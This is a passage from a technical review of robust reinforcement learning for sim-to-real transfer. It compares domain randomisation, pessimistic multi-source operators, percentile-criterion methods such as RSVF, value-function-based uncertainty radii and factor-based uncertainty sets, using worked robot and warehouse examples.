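SPiDR adds a penalty for this distance to the cost during training. Measuring the distance requires real data, so the algorithm uses the disagreement between simulators instead. On two real robots it stayed within the cost limits and earned at least as much reward as ordinary domain randomisation. But the disagreement does not reflect errors that all the simulators share. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, note that domain randomisation offers no safety guarantee at deployment, and that SPiDR's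 guarantee depends on the uncertainty set it assumes.

Domain randomisation has a guarantee in some problems. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model the simulator as a family of Markov decision processes and assume that the real environment belongs to it. The policy must have memory, so that it can learn from experience which environment it is in, and every state must be reachable from every other in a limited expected number of steps. If the family is finite and its members differ clearly, the return lost over $H$ steps grows only as $\log^3 H$. Without clear differences, or with an infinite family that varies smoothly, the loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$.

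The condition on reaching every state is essential, because a policy that identifies its environment by trial and error must be able to recover from its errors. A robot that has fallen off the ramp cannot go back and take the corridor. Chen, Hu and colleagues construct a family that violates the condition, in which the loss grows in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of simulators $N$ grows, and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) gives the rate as $N^3 \log N$.

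Domain randomisation requires the target to lie in the family of environments it trains on, just as the robust guarantee requires the target to lie in the uncertainty set. But the robust guarantee holds even for policies without memory and in problems where a single mistake can't be undone.

### A proxy that never overestimates

*Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general version of the argument. Its learner has several source environments and no target data, but it has an upper bound on the distance between each source and the target. Since it cannot compute a policy's return in the target, $R(\pi, P^T)$, it maximises a proxy $f(\pi)$. The only requirement is that $f(\pi) \le R(\pi, P^T)$ for every policy $\pi$. The robust value meets this requirement whenever the uncertainty set contains the target.

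Let $\pi_f$ be the policy with the highest proxy value, and call $R(\pi, P^T) - f(\pi)$ the pessimism of the proxy about $\pi$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the return lost by $\pi_f$ is at most the largest pessimism about any policy:

$$R(\pi^T, P^T) - R(\pi_f, P^T) \;\le\; \max_\pi \big\{ R(\pi, P^T) - f(\pi) \big\}$$

The proof splits the lost return into three parts:

$$\big[R(\pi^T, P^T) - f(\pi^T)\big] + \big[f(\pi^T) - f(\pi_f)\big] + \big[f(\pi_f) - R(\pi_f, P^T)\big]$$

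The middle part cannot be positive because $\pi_f$ has the highest proxy value, and the last part cannot be positive because the proxy never overestimates. This leaves only the pessimism about $\pi^T$, the best policy for the target. The proof therefore gives a sharper result than the inequality, since the bound depends only on pessimism about the best policy, however much the proxy underestimates bad ones.

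In the one-step example with a radius of 0.9, the robust value of the risky action is 0 and its return in the target is 0.81. The bound on the lost return is therefore 0.81, and the actual loss is 0.21.

### Combining several sources

With several sources, the learner can draw a ball around each one. If the radius is at least the known bound, every ball contains the target, and every ball gives a valid floor. Zhang and colleagues list four simple ways to combine them:

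- average the robust values from the different balls;
- take the highest robust value;
- draw a single ball around the average of the source kernels;
- use only the kernels that lie in all the balls at once.

All four give valid floors. But Zhang and colleagues want a method for sources that cannot share their data or models, such as the individual vehicles of a ride-hailing company, and they find all four impractical there. They combine the sources inside the Bellman equation instead, so that each source only has to send a table of estimated values to a central server. With $K$ sources, and $\mathcal{U}_k(s,a)$ for the ball around source $k$, the averaged operator is

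$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \; \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_k(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s') V(s')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The minimal-pessimism operator replaces the average with a maximum:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \max_{k} \; \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_k(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s') V(s')$$

At each state and action, it uses whichever source gives the highest floor.

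Both operators converge to values no higher than the true value. The target's next-state distribution lies in every ball, so for any value function $V$, each of the $K$ minima is at most the expected value under the target. Their average and maximum are therefore also at most that value, and one pass of either operator gives no more than one pass of the ordinary Bellman equation for the target. Raising next-state values never lowers the result of a pass, so the inequality holds after any number of passes from the same starting values. Each pass also shrinks errors by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so both calculations converge, and their limits are no higher than the true value.

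The maximum can beat every single source. Suppose a route has two difficult stretches, and in the target the robot gets through each with probability 0.9. Source A has the correct probability for the first stretch but 0.7 for the second, and source B has the reverse. The radius is 0.2 in total variation, and completing the route earns a reward of 1, with no discounting.

| | First stretch | Second stretch | Whole route |
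|---|---|---|---|
| Source A alone | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Source B alone | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Averaged operator | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Minimal-pessimism operator | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Target | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The minimal-pessimism operator uses source A for the first stretch and source B for the second. Zhang and colleagues prove that its value is never below the robust value from any single source or the value from the averaged operator. The averaged operator has a weaker guarantee. For total variation and Wasserstein distances, its value is at least the robust value from a single ball around the average kernel. But it can fall below the robust value from the best single source, because one source that is much worse than the target lowers the average. Researchers call this negative transfer.

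Taking a maximum is also risky, because the result is a valid floor only if every ball contains the target. If the designer underestimates the distance of one source that is much easier than the target, that source may well give the highest value, and the maximum will then be the one wrong value. Averaging the values would reduce the effect of the mistake.

Sampling noise is another difficulty, since the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Zhang and colleagues remove this bias with multi-level Monte Carlo, which combines estimates from randomly sized batches but requires extra samples. On the cart-pole task, a version with some remaining bias still gave a conservative estimate and outperformed the baseline.

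### The recycling robot

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment uses a robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low, and at each step it can search for a can or wait for someone to bring one. A successful search earns a high reward and leaves the battery level unchanged, while a failed search drains the battery and brings a large penalty. Waiting earns a small reward.

A search succeeds with probability 0.1 in the target and between 0.85 and 0.9 in the seven sources. The radius is 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.95. Domain randomisation and a non-robust version of the maximum method learned to search at both battery levels. The two robust methods tended to wait, and they earned 195% more in the target.

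Zhang and colleagues then computed the worst-case value of each policy over small balls around the target:

| Policy | Test radius 0.01 | Test radius 0.05 | Test radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged operator | 134.45 | 82.05 | 55.17 |
| Minimal-pessimism operator | 134.45 | 82.05 | 55.17 |
| Domain randomisation | 53.49 | 50.70 | 47.58 |
| Training against disturbed actions | 61.06 | 55.39 | 49.58 |
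| An earlier distributionally robust method | 53.86 | 52.41 | 50.70 |
| Best policy for the target | 148.30 | 95.35 | 67.84 |

The earlier distributionally robust method barely outperformed domain randomisation, so training against a worst case is not enough by itself. The two new methods came within 10% of the best policy for the target at the smallest test radius and within 19% at the largest. The remaining gap comes from having no target data.

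Robust methods do better here because the target is far worse than every source. Domain randomisation averages over seven environments that all make searching look good, with success probabilities between 0.85 and 0.9, and no mixture of these comes near the target's 0.1. In the robust methods, an adversary with a total variation radius of 0.8 can lower a success probability of 0.9 to 0.1. The worst case in the set is therefore almost the real environment, and a policy that plans for it is close to one that plans for the target.

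Taking the maximum robust value over the sources selects the tightest lower bound, but that bound need not come from the source most like the target, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues suggest. In this experiment, a source at 0.9 is further from the target than a source at 0.85 but gives a higher lower bound (0.1 against 0.05).

In a second experiment with the same structure, the manager of a computing cluster must decide whether to start each new task at once or queue it. Starting a task earns a reward but may push the cluster towards a state in which it is full and earns nothing. The probability of this is 0.9 in the target and 0.1 to 0.15 in the seven sources, and the radius is again 0.8. The robust methods earned 183% more than the baselines in the target. Under small further shifts, their worst-case values were 11% to 141% higher than the best baseline's, and 78% to 88% of what the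 best policy for the target achieved.

The gains were smaller in a vehicle-routing test. Both robust methods had an average route distance of 4.01, compared with 4.53 for domain randomisation and 5.20 for training on a single source, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. The robust methods' planned routes also changed less when new requests arrived.

Zhang and colleagues tested negative transfer separately in FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent can slip on ice. Two of the sources were at total variation distances of 0.01 and 0.02 from the target, and the third was at 0.3. The minimal-pessimism operator avoided the harm from the distant source. It also avoided negative transfer on cart-pole and in a version of the recycling robot with one misleading source.

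Neither the robot nor the cluster experiment includes a target as good as its sources, where caution would reduce performance most. Robust training uses no target data, so the robot would have learned the same policy of waiting even for a target where searches succeed 90% of the time.

### A better floor is not always a better policy

Zhang and colleagues write that a higher proxy value "directly translates into better performance". Their proof shows only that the bound on the lost return gets smaller. For example, suppose that in the target the ramp is worth 84.6 and the corridor 81, as in the warehouse with a topple probability of 0.06, and that the learner can choose between two proxies:

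| | Ramp | Corridor | Largest pessimism | Chosen route | Lost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 60 | 55 | 26 | ramp | 0 |
| Proxy B | 65 | 70 | 19.6 | corridor | 3.6 |
| Target | 84.6 | 81 | | | |

Proxy B is closer to the truth for both routes and raises the guaranteed return from 60 to 70, but it leads to the worse choice. A policy depends on how the proxy ranks the options, and a proxy with a tighter floor can rank them wrongly. A tighter floor may also make no difference. In the main robot experiment and the cluster experiment, the minimal-pessimism operator scored the same as the averaged operator at every test radius, although its floor is at least as high.

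The bound can also be too loose to be useful. With the discount factor and radius from the robot experiment, the machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks has a robust value of about 1.2, but its true value is 20 in a target where it never breaks. The theorem then allows a loss of up to about 18.8.

### Where the radius comes from

The argument for a set large enough to contain the target depends on a valid upper bound on the shift. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) objects that robust methods in general implicitly assume knowledge of the shift, because they fix the uncertainty set in advance. Zhang and colleagues answer that domain experts can often supply the bound, or that the learner can estimate it from a little target data, which could also tighten the radius. Awad and colleagues note that robotics engineers often know the limits of physical quantities such as friction or payload,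 and can derive a distance bound from them if the dynamics vary smoothly with those quantities.

Some deployments can avoid the assumption. Tangri and Calliess test each new policy on data from a safe policy already running in the target. They reweight this data to calculate an upper bound on the new policy's expected safety cost, and deploy the policy only if the bound is within the cost limit. Their guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is. But it covers safety costs, not lost return, and it requires such a safe policy to be running already.

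When nothing is known about the shift, Zhang and colleagues suggest a total variation radius of 1, the largest possible. They accept that this is over-conservative but argue that it still helps to prevent large drops in performance. The formula with the single number $\alpha$, which Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, also use, shows what happens at this radius:

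$$\max_\alpha \Big\{ \sum_{s'} P^0(s' \mid s,a)\,[V(s')]_\alpha - \alpha + \min_{s'} [V(s')]_\alpha \Big\} = V_{\min}$$

The capped values $[V]_\alpha$ never exceed $\alpha$, so the first two terms add up to at most zero. They reach zero at $\alpha = V_{\min}$, which leaves only the lowest value of any state, so the result no longer depends on the source kernel $P^0$. Every source now gives the same ball, so having several does not help either.

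The robust value is still a valid lower bound, but the policy no longer avoids risk. The adversary can cause a disaster after any action, so all actions have the same worst-case future and the policy takes the largest immediate reward, as it does under contamination with $R = 1$. In the warehouse, neither the ramp nor the corridor gives any immediate reward at the fork, so the robot has no reason to prefer the safe route. A radius of 1 therefore does not protect against large drops in the way that Zhang and colleagues suggest.

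They concede that domain randomisation can outperform their method when the prior knowledge used to build the set is inaccurate, because the resulting policy may be too conservative. They argue that their method still performs reliably across all scenarios, which matters most when failure has serious consequences. This is convincing if the designer has a sound bound on the shift and good reason to fear the worst part of the set. In the one-step example, the safe action has the higher expected return only if the chance that Good turns into Bad is above $0.21/(0.21+0.6)$, or about 26%, and a total variation radius contains no information about that chance.

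## The case for guarding against probable models only

In the one-step example, suppose the designer assigns probability $q$ to Good turning into Bad and $1-q$ to Good turning into Fine. If the uncertainty set contains both targets, the robust policy takes the safe action however small $q$ is. A designer who is willing to use $q$ can be less cautious. Ranking actions by the return they achieve with 95% probability favours the risky action as long as $q$ is at most 5%, and ranking them by average return favours it until $q$ reaches 26%.

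Most research on guarding only against probable models concerns a learner with a fixed batch of transitions recorded in the same system where it will run. The environment therefore does not shift, and sampling error is the only source of uncertainty about the true kernel $P^*$. The central claim is that a set built to contain $P^*$ is larger than the guarantee requires.

### The percentile criterion

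A Bayesian designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible kernels, and updates it on the recorded data $\mathcal{D}$ to get a posterior. The percentile criterion asks for the policy with the highest return that the designer can promise at confidence $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big[\, R(\pi, P^*) \ge y \;\big|\; \mathcal{D} \,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

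The probability is over kernels. $R$ already averages over the randomness of individual runs, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the policy's expected return is at least $y$ with 95% posterior probability.

Finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, so researchers maximise a lower bound on $y$ instead. The usual bound is the robust value over a confidence region, a set that contains $P^*$ with probability $1-\delta$. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that this gives up a good deal of return, because a 95% guarantee does not require a 95% region.

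A poster for the same paper, by Russel and Petrik, gives a small example in which an action can lead to three states worth 10, 5 and −1, and the data contain 4, 6 and 1 transitions to them. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over probability vectors) with parameters 5, 7 and 2. Under this posterior, the action is worth 5.9 on average, and at least 5.1 with probability 0.8.

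The usual method uses a total variation ball around the posterior mean that is large enough to hold 80% of the posterior. Its radius is about 0.2, so the adversary can move 0.2 of probability from the best state to the worst, which gives a worst-case value of 3.7. A ball of radius 0.07 around the same centre has a worst-case value of 5.1. (The poster gives 2.1 and 5.8 for these two bounds, but its posterior yields 3.7 and 5.1.) The smaller ball contains the true distribution with a probability of only about 0.2, but its worst case is a valid lower bound on the action's value with probability 0.8, because most of the distributions outside it differ from the centre in ways that raise that value or barely change it.

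### Two arguments against confidence regions

Petrik and Russell start from a lemma about the robust Bellman equation. Let $\hat v$ be the robust value function of the policy that the learner will deploy. Suppose that, for the action the policy takes in each state,

$$\min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\hat v(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} P^*(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat v(s')$$

Then $\hat v$ is at most the policy's true value in every state. A set that contains $P^*$ always satisfies the inequality, but so does any set with a member at least as bad as $P^*$, as measured by $\hat v$.

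Their first argument is that the learner does not need the inequality to hold for all value functions at once. A confidence region gives that guarantee with probability $1-\delta$, which covers even a value function picked after seeing the true kernel $P^*$. The ball of radius 0.07 fails to do so whenever the true distribution lies outside it, because some value function then breaks the bound. But the learner computes $\hat v$ from the data, without seeing $P^*$, so it is enough for the inequality to hold with probability $1-\delta$ for each value function separately.

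The second argument is that the inequality only has to hold for the value function $\hat v$ of the policy the learner deploys, rather than for each value function. A confidence region gives a valid bound for every policy, but the learner deploys only one.

Both arguments take the Bayesian view, in which $\hat v$ is fixed once the data are known and the true kernel is random. In a frequentist guarantee, the kernel is fixed and the data are random, so $\hat v$ varies with the same sampling errors that the set has to cover. Russel and Petrik accept in the conference version that their method does not work when a frequentist guarantee is required. The method also depends on the prior, and a badly wrong prior can make the stated confidence wrong when data are scarce.

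### Building the set from the value function

Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), has to resolve a circularity. The best set depends on the robust value function, which depends on the set. It works through a growing list of candidate value functions:

1. For each candidate $v$ and each state-action pair, draw kernels from the posterior (1,000 in the experiments), compute the expected next-state value under each, and find the level $g(v)$ that all but a share $\delta/(SA)$ of them reach. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and dividing by $SA$ makes all the bounds hold together with probability $1-\delta$.
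2. Find the smallest ball that contains, for every $v$ on the list, at least one distribution with an expected value of $g(v)$ or less. The algorithm chooses the centre as well as the radius.
3. Solve the robust problem for these balls. If they also pass the test for the new robust value function, stop. Otherwise add that function to the list and start again.

When the list contains only one value function, the smallest ball has a radius of zero, so the set is a single pessimistic distribution. That distribution is almost certainly not the true one, but the bound is still valid. The loop is not guaranteed to end, so the implementation switches to ordinary Bayesian regions after 100 rounds.

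The experiments compared RSVF with a Bayesian region and with a region from the Hoeffding inequality, which uses no prior. In the simplest test, one action led to five states worth 1 to 5. Across 200 simulated datasets at 95% confidence, the RSVF bound exceeded the true value about 5% of the time, which is the rate the criterion allows. The bounds from the two regions never exceeded it, so they were more cautious than the designer had asked.

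On RiverSwim, a small benchmark problem, the Bayesian region was only slightly tighter than the Hoeffding one, and RSVF was much tighter than both. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reports that RSVF's bounds were almost twice as tight as the Bayesian region's on a model of an invasive species, where a manager decides when to pay for treatment. No robust method's bound failed even once on either problem, so RSVF was still too cautious. Russel and Petrik attribute this to dividing $\delta$ among all state-action pairs, constructing the sets approximately, and rectangularity.

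These figures measure the sum of lost return and the pessimism of the forecast. They show that RSVF makes better forecasts, but not how much more return its policies achieved.

### A radius that matches the error in value

Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without a prior. Their learner estimates a kernel $\hat P$ from the data and draws a ball around it, with a radius for each state-action pair that shrinks as the number of samples $N(s,a)$ grows. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy to compete with and $\pi^R$ the robust policy. The lost return splits into two terms:

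$$R(\pi^*, P^*) - R(\pi^R, P^*) = \underbrace{R(\pi^*, P^*) - \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi^R, P)}_{\Delta_1} + \underbrace{\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi^R, P) - R(\pi^R, P^*)}_{\Delta_2}$$

If the set contains $P^*$, then $\Delta_2$ cannot be positive, and $\Delta_1$ alone bounds the loss. For total variation, containment with high probability needs a radius of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S \log(SA/\delta)}{8\,N(s,a)}}$$

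The factor $S$ appears because the ball has to cover estimation errors in every direction in which a distribution over $S$ states can vary. This makes $\mathcal{U}$ large and its worst-case value low, so $\Delta_1$ is large.

The expected next-state value is a single number, and its estimation error does not grow with $S$ in this way. By Bernstein's inequality, the error is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(V)\,\log(1/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}$$

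plus a smaller term, where $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is the variance of the next state's value. A chi-squared ball of radius $\sigma$ lowers the expected value by at most $\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$, which has the same form. The two match when $\sigma$ is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/N(s,a)$, with no factor of $S$. Wang, Xiong and Zou use

$$\sigma(s,a) = \frac{48}{N(s,a)} \log\frac{4SAN}{(1-\gamma)\delta}$$

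where $N$ is the size of the whole dataset. They then split $\Delta_2$ again, into the amount by which the adversary lowers the value under $\hat P$ and the error from using $\hat P$ in place of $P^*$. The radius makes the first amount cancel the main part of the second. What remains of $\Delta_2$ may be positive, but it is small, so the worst-case value lies almost below the true one.

The improvement in sample complexity is large. In the table, $C$ measures how poorly the dataset covers the states and actions that $\pi^*$ visits, and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss.

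| Radius | Set contains $P^*$ with high probability | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-based | yes | $\dfrac{S^2 C}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2}$ |
| Value-function-based | not necessarily | $\dfrac{S C}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}$, once the dataset passes a minimum size |

The larger requirement is $S/(1-\gamma)$ times the smaller one, or 10,000 times for 100 states and $\gamma = 0.99$. The smaller requirement matches the known lower bound for this problem up to logarithmic factors, so no other method can improve on it by more than those factors.

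Wang, Xiong and Zou also state that the value-function-based set is a subset of the distribution-based one. With their constants, this is false for small problems. Take 10 actions, 10,000 samples of each state-action pair, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$:

| | 20 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation radius of the distribution-based set | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Largest total variation distance that the value-function-based set can reach | 0.19 | 0.21 |

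The claim requires at least 96 states, and usually several hundred once the logarithmic terms are included. With fewer states, the set meant to be less conservative can be the larger one. The paper's tests used problems with 30 and 16 states. The new method found the best policy with less data than planning on $\hat P$ directly, and about as quickly as a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely visited actions. The tests did not include the distribution-based radius, so only the theorem supports the claim that the new radius is better.

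The drawback is that the robust value is no longer a certified lower bound on performance, since $\Delta_2$ may be positive. RSVF keeps this guarantee, but only for one policy and with a trusted prior. Wang, Xiong and Zou give up the guarantee to get a better bound on the loss.

### Averaging over the posterior

A designer who already has a posterior can go further and drop the minimum altogether:

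$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \text{posterior}} \big[ R(\pi, P) \big]$$

This is the objective of domain randomisation, but with a posterior learned from data instead of a range of simulators chosen by the designer. In both cases, the best policy generally has memory.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate the benefit with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains no plays of the second. A method with a large enough penalty for uncertainty plays the first machine for all 100 rounds, even if the second pays out 90% of the time. A policy trained on the posterior average tries the second machine, then settles on whichever seems better. If the second machine is worse, the policy plays it for a few rounds before settling on the first.

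Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 neural-network models on the data and treats them as samples from the posterior. It simulates each training run inside one model and stops the run when the models disagree more than they ever do on the recorded data. Conservative methods typically limit simulated runs to a few steps because model errors accumulate. Ni and colleagues found that without a penalty the runs must be long. A short run relies on the learner's estimate of all later rewards, and that estimate tends to be too high. After 200 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting reduces the estimate's weight to 13%. NEUBAY's runs often lasted 64 to 512 steps, and when the researchers made the stopping rule stricter, returns often fell to near zero.

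On the standard benchmarks, where 100 is roughly the score of an expert policy, NEUBAY came close to the best conservative methods on one group of tasks and fell well behind on another:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based only) |
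| D4RL AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based only) |

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets. It did well on data from poor policies and on mixed data with moderate coverage, but badly on data from a narrow range of behaviour, where it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets.

Ni and colleagues also tested how caution affects performance by adding an uncertainty penalty of varying size to NEUBAY. On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty left the average score at about 80, a larger one cut it to 73.1, and the largest cut it to 57.4. The best amount of caution depends on the dataset, though. On one dataset for a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The researchers chose two of NEUBAY's other settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, as their competitors did. A designer who cannot do that needs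 another way to choose the penalty.

### Choosing the radius by results

Since a confidence level of 90% or 95% is a convention, one alternative is to try several radii and keep the one that performs best on data that the learner has not used. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study this for one-off decisions, such as choosing a portfolio, where the reward $f(x, Y)$ is a smooth concave function of the decision $x$ and depends on a random outcome $Y$. In their version the adversary may pick any distribution $Q$ but pays for its divergence $D$ from the data's distribution $\hat P$. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how cheap the divergence is, so raising it has the same effect as enlarging the radius. For small $\lambda$,

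$$\min_{Q} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[f] + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} D(Q, \hat P) \Big\} \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[f] - c\,\lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}[f]$$

where $c$ depends only on the choice of divergence. A little robustness is therefore almost the same as a penalty on variance. It moves the decision away from the best one by an amount proportional to $\lambda$. The expected reward is flat at its maximum, so the move costs only an amount proportional to $\lambda^2$. The variance is generally not flat there, and it falls in proportion to $\lambda$.

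In a portfolio problem with ten assets and 50 months of data, a modest amount of robustness cut the variance of the reward by 42% and reduced expected utility by 0.07%. In a medical classification problem, it cut the variance by about 33% and raised the average score by 1.1%. Gotoh and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by resampling the real one, to plot the mean against the variance for a range of $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda$ by the mean alone would have given no robustness in the portfolio problem. The traditional confidence levels of 90% to 99% gave solutions at the very conservative end of the curve.

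Their theory covers only small $\lambda$ and requires decisions that vary smoothly. The lost return behaves differently in a Markov decision process with a few discrete actions. In the one-step example, it stays at zero up to a radius of 0.75 and then jumps to 0.21, so it never grows with the square of the radius.

A designer can also choose the radius to get a performance guarantee. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) shows that, with a suitable radius, the robust value, which is a worst-case cost, is with high probability an upper bound on the robust policy's true cost. Both converge to the optimal cost as data accumulate. The proof covers any distance that meets a few conditions, including a concentration inequality, which limits how far the data's distribution is likely to be from the true one. Total variation, Kullback–Leibler, chi-squared and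 Wasserstein all qualify.

Ramani also gives a counterexample in which planning on the estimated model, with no robustness, fails to provide such a bound at high confidence levels, whatever the sample size. This supports a radius above zero but does not settle how small the radius can be, because a certificate based on concentration of the whole distribution has to allow for errors in every direction, a requirement that RSVF and the value-function-based radius were designed to avoid.

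### When the target is a different environment

All these methods take their probabilities from recorded data. If the data come from the source environment and the policy will run in a different target environment, the probabilities are about the wrong kernel. Suppose the warehouse robot has made 20,000 attempts at a dry ramp and succeeded in 95% of them. The percentile criterion then gives a lower bound of 85.3 on the return by the ramp, with 95% confidence. If the real ramp is wet and the robot gets up it only 70% of the time, the return is 63. The bootstrap does not help, since it resamples the attempts on the dry ramp.

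In Ramani's analysis, when the target distribution differs from the sampled one, the bound on lost performance has a statistical part, which typically vanishes as the sample grows, and a part for the mismatch, which does not. Wang, Xiong and Zou assume that the target and sampled environments are the same, and Ni and colleagues test on the system that produced their data.

Part of the case still holds under environment shift, because Petrik and Russell's lemma applies to any true kernel. The uncertainty set therefore does not have to contain the target. In the one-step example where Good becomes Fine, the target is at a total variation distance of 0.9 from the source. A ball of radius 0.09, a tenth of what is needed to contain the target, already lowers the risky action's value to 0.81. This is exactly its value in the target, so the bound is valid. But if Good becomes Bad, the target is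 at the same distance and the risky action earns nothing, so the bound of 0.81 is far too high. The smaller ball is safe only if the designer knows something about the direction of the shift.

A Bayesian could supply this knowledge as a prior over target kernels. RSVF needs only samples of plausible kernels, so a designer could draw them from a range of wet and dry ramps. However, source data cannot correct such a prior, even when the choice of action depends on it. In the example that opened this section, a designer who puts $q$ at 3% takes the risky action under the percentile criterion, and one who puts it at 10% takes the safe one.

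In 2024, Wang, Sun and Zou, in *A Unified Principle of Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, responded by giving each kind of error its own share of a single radius:

$$\mathcal{U}(s,a) = \big\{\, p : D(p, \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)) \le \sigma + \kappa(s,a) \,\big\}$$

Here $\sigma$ covers the mismatch between source and target, and $\kappa(s,a)$ covers scarce data and shrinks as $N(s,a)$ grows. Earlier methods handled the two separately, either by adding a reward penalty to an uncertainty set or by nesting one set inside another. A single ball is simpler, and ordinary robust value iteration solves the resulting problem in polynomial time.

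The argument about sampling error also applies to $\kappa$. For total variation, the researchers give a distribution-based version, $\sqrt{S\log(SA/\delta)/(2N(s,a))}$, and a value-function-based one, $\log(SA/\delta)/N(s,a)$. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 samples per state-action pair, the first is 0.78 and the second is 0.001. The difference matters most when $\sigma$ is large. If $\sigma = 0.8$, the distribution-based version makes the radius $\sigma + \kappa$ exceed 1, so the set contains every kernel and the policy considers only immediate rewards. Keeping the radius below 1 would take more than 150,000 samples per pair. With the value-function-based version, the radius is 0.801.

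The mismatch share does not shrink in this way. Wang, Sun and Zou leave $\sigma$ to domain experts and treat it as fixed in advance. Their theorems bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best robust policy for a ball of radius $\sigma$ around the source, but not how much performance that robust policy loses in the target. With unlimited data, $\kappa$ disappears, but the large ball that made the policy too cautious remains.

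## The case for changing the shape of the set

A designer who needs a large radius can still remove environments from the set, because many of the changes that a ball allows have no physical cause. A rectangular set also lets the transition probabilities for every state and action be at their worst at once, although a single cause such as friction may affect many of them together.

A designer can narrow the changes that the uncertainty set allows at each state and action, or link the changes at different states. The best-known proposal was meant to link changes across states, but its gains come from narrowing the set at each state and action.

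### One cause acting on two states

Suppose the robot must climb a ramp and then push a pallet to the dock, and that finishing the route earns 1, with no discounting. One unknown number $x$ between 0 and 1, the slipperiness of the floor, affects both steps. The robot gets up the ramp with probability $0.95 - 0.3x$. The pallet slides more easily on a slippery floor, so the push succeeds with probability $0.65 + 0.3x$. The worst return over all possible floors is

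$$\min_{0 \le x \le 1} (0.95 - 0.3x)(0.65 + 0.3x) = 0.6175$$

which occurs at both $x=0$ and $x=1$. The smallest rectangular set that contains all these floors also contains an environment that is slippery under the ramp and dry under the pallet. Both steps then succeed with probability 0.65, and the return is 0.4225. If another route always earns 0.5, the robust policy for the rectangular set takes it and loses at least 0.1175 on every real floor.

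The result changes if a slippery floor makes pushing harder too, so that both steps succeed with probability $0.95 - 0.3x$. The worst floor is then $x = 1$, and the return on it is $0.65^2 = 0.4225$, the same as the rectangular worst case. Letting the adversary choose the floor separately for each step doesn't lower the return, because the same floor is worst for both. A shared cause therefore makes a rectangular set too pessimistic only if the environment that is worst for one state is not the worst for another.

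### Sets built from shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, wanted a set that links states but still allows efficient computation. They write every next-state distribution as a mixture of the same $r$ factors:

$$P(\cdot \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\, w_i, \qquad w_i \in \mathcal{W}_i$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a distribution over next states, and the transition distribution at state $s$ and action $a$ is the average of the factors under known, fixed weights $u_{sa}(i)$ that add up to 1. The adversary chooses each factor from its own set $\mathcal{W}_i$, independently of the other factors, so the uncertainty set is called r-rectangular. Changing one factor changes the transitions at every state and action that uses it. Goyal and Grand-Clement's motivating example is medicine, where a patient's genetics and physiology influence the transitions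 between all the stages of a disease.

The robust Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i) \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}_i} \sum_{s'} w(s') V(s') \Big\}$$

Each pass of value iteration solves one minimisation per factor and uses the results for all states, whereas an ordinary (s,a)-rectangular set needs one for each state-action pair. Goyal and Grand-Clement also prove that there is always an optimal deterministic policy, which is not true of s-rectangular sets.

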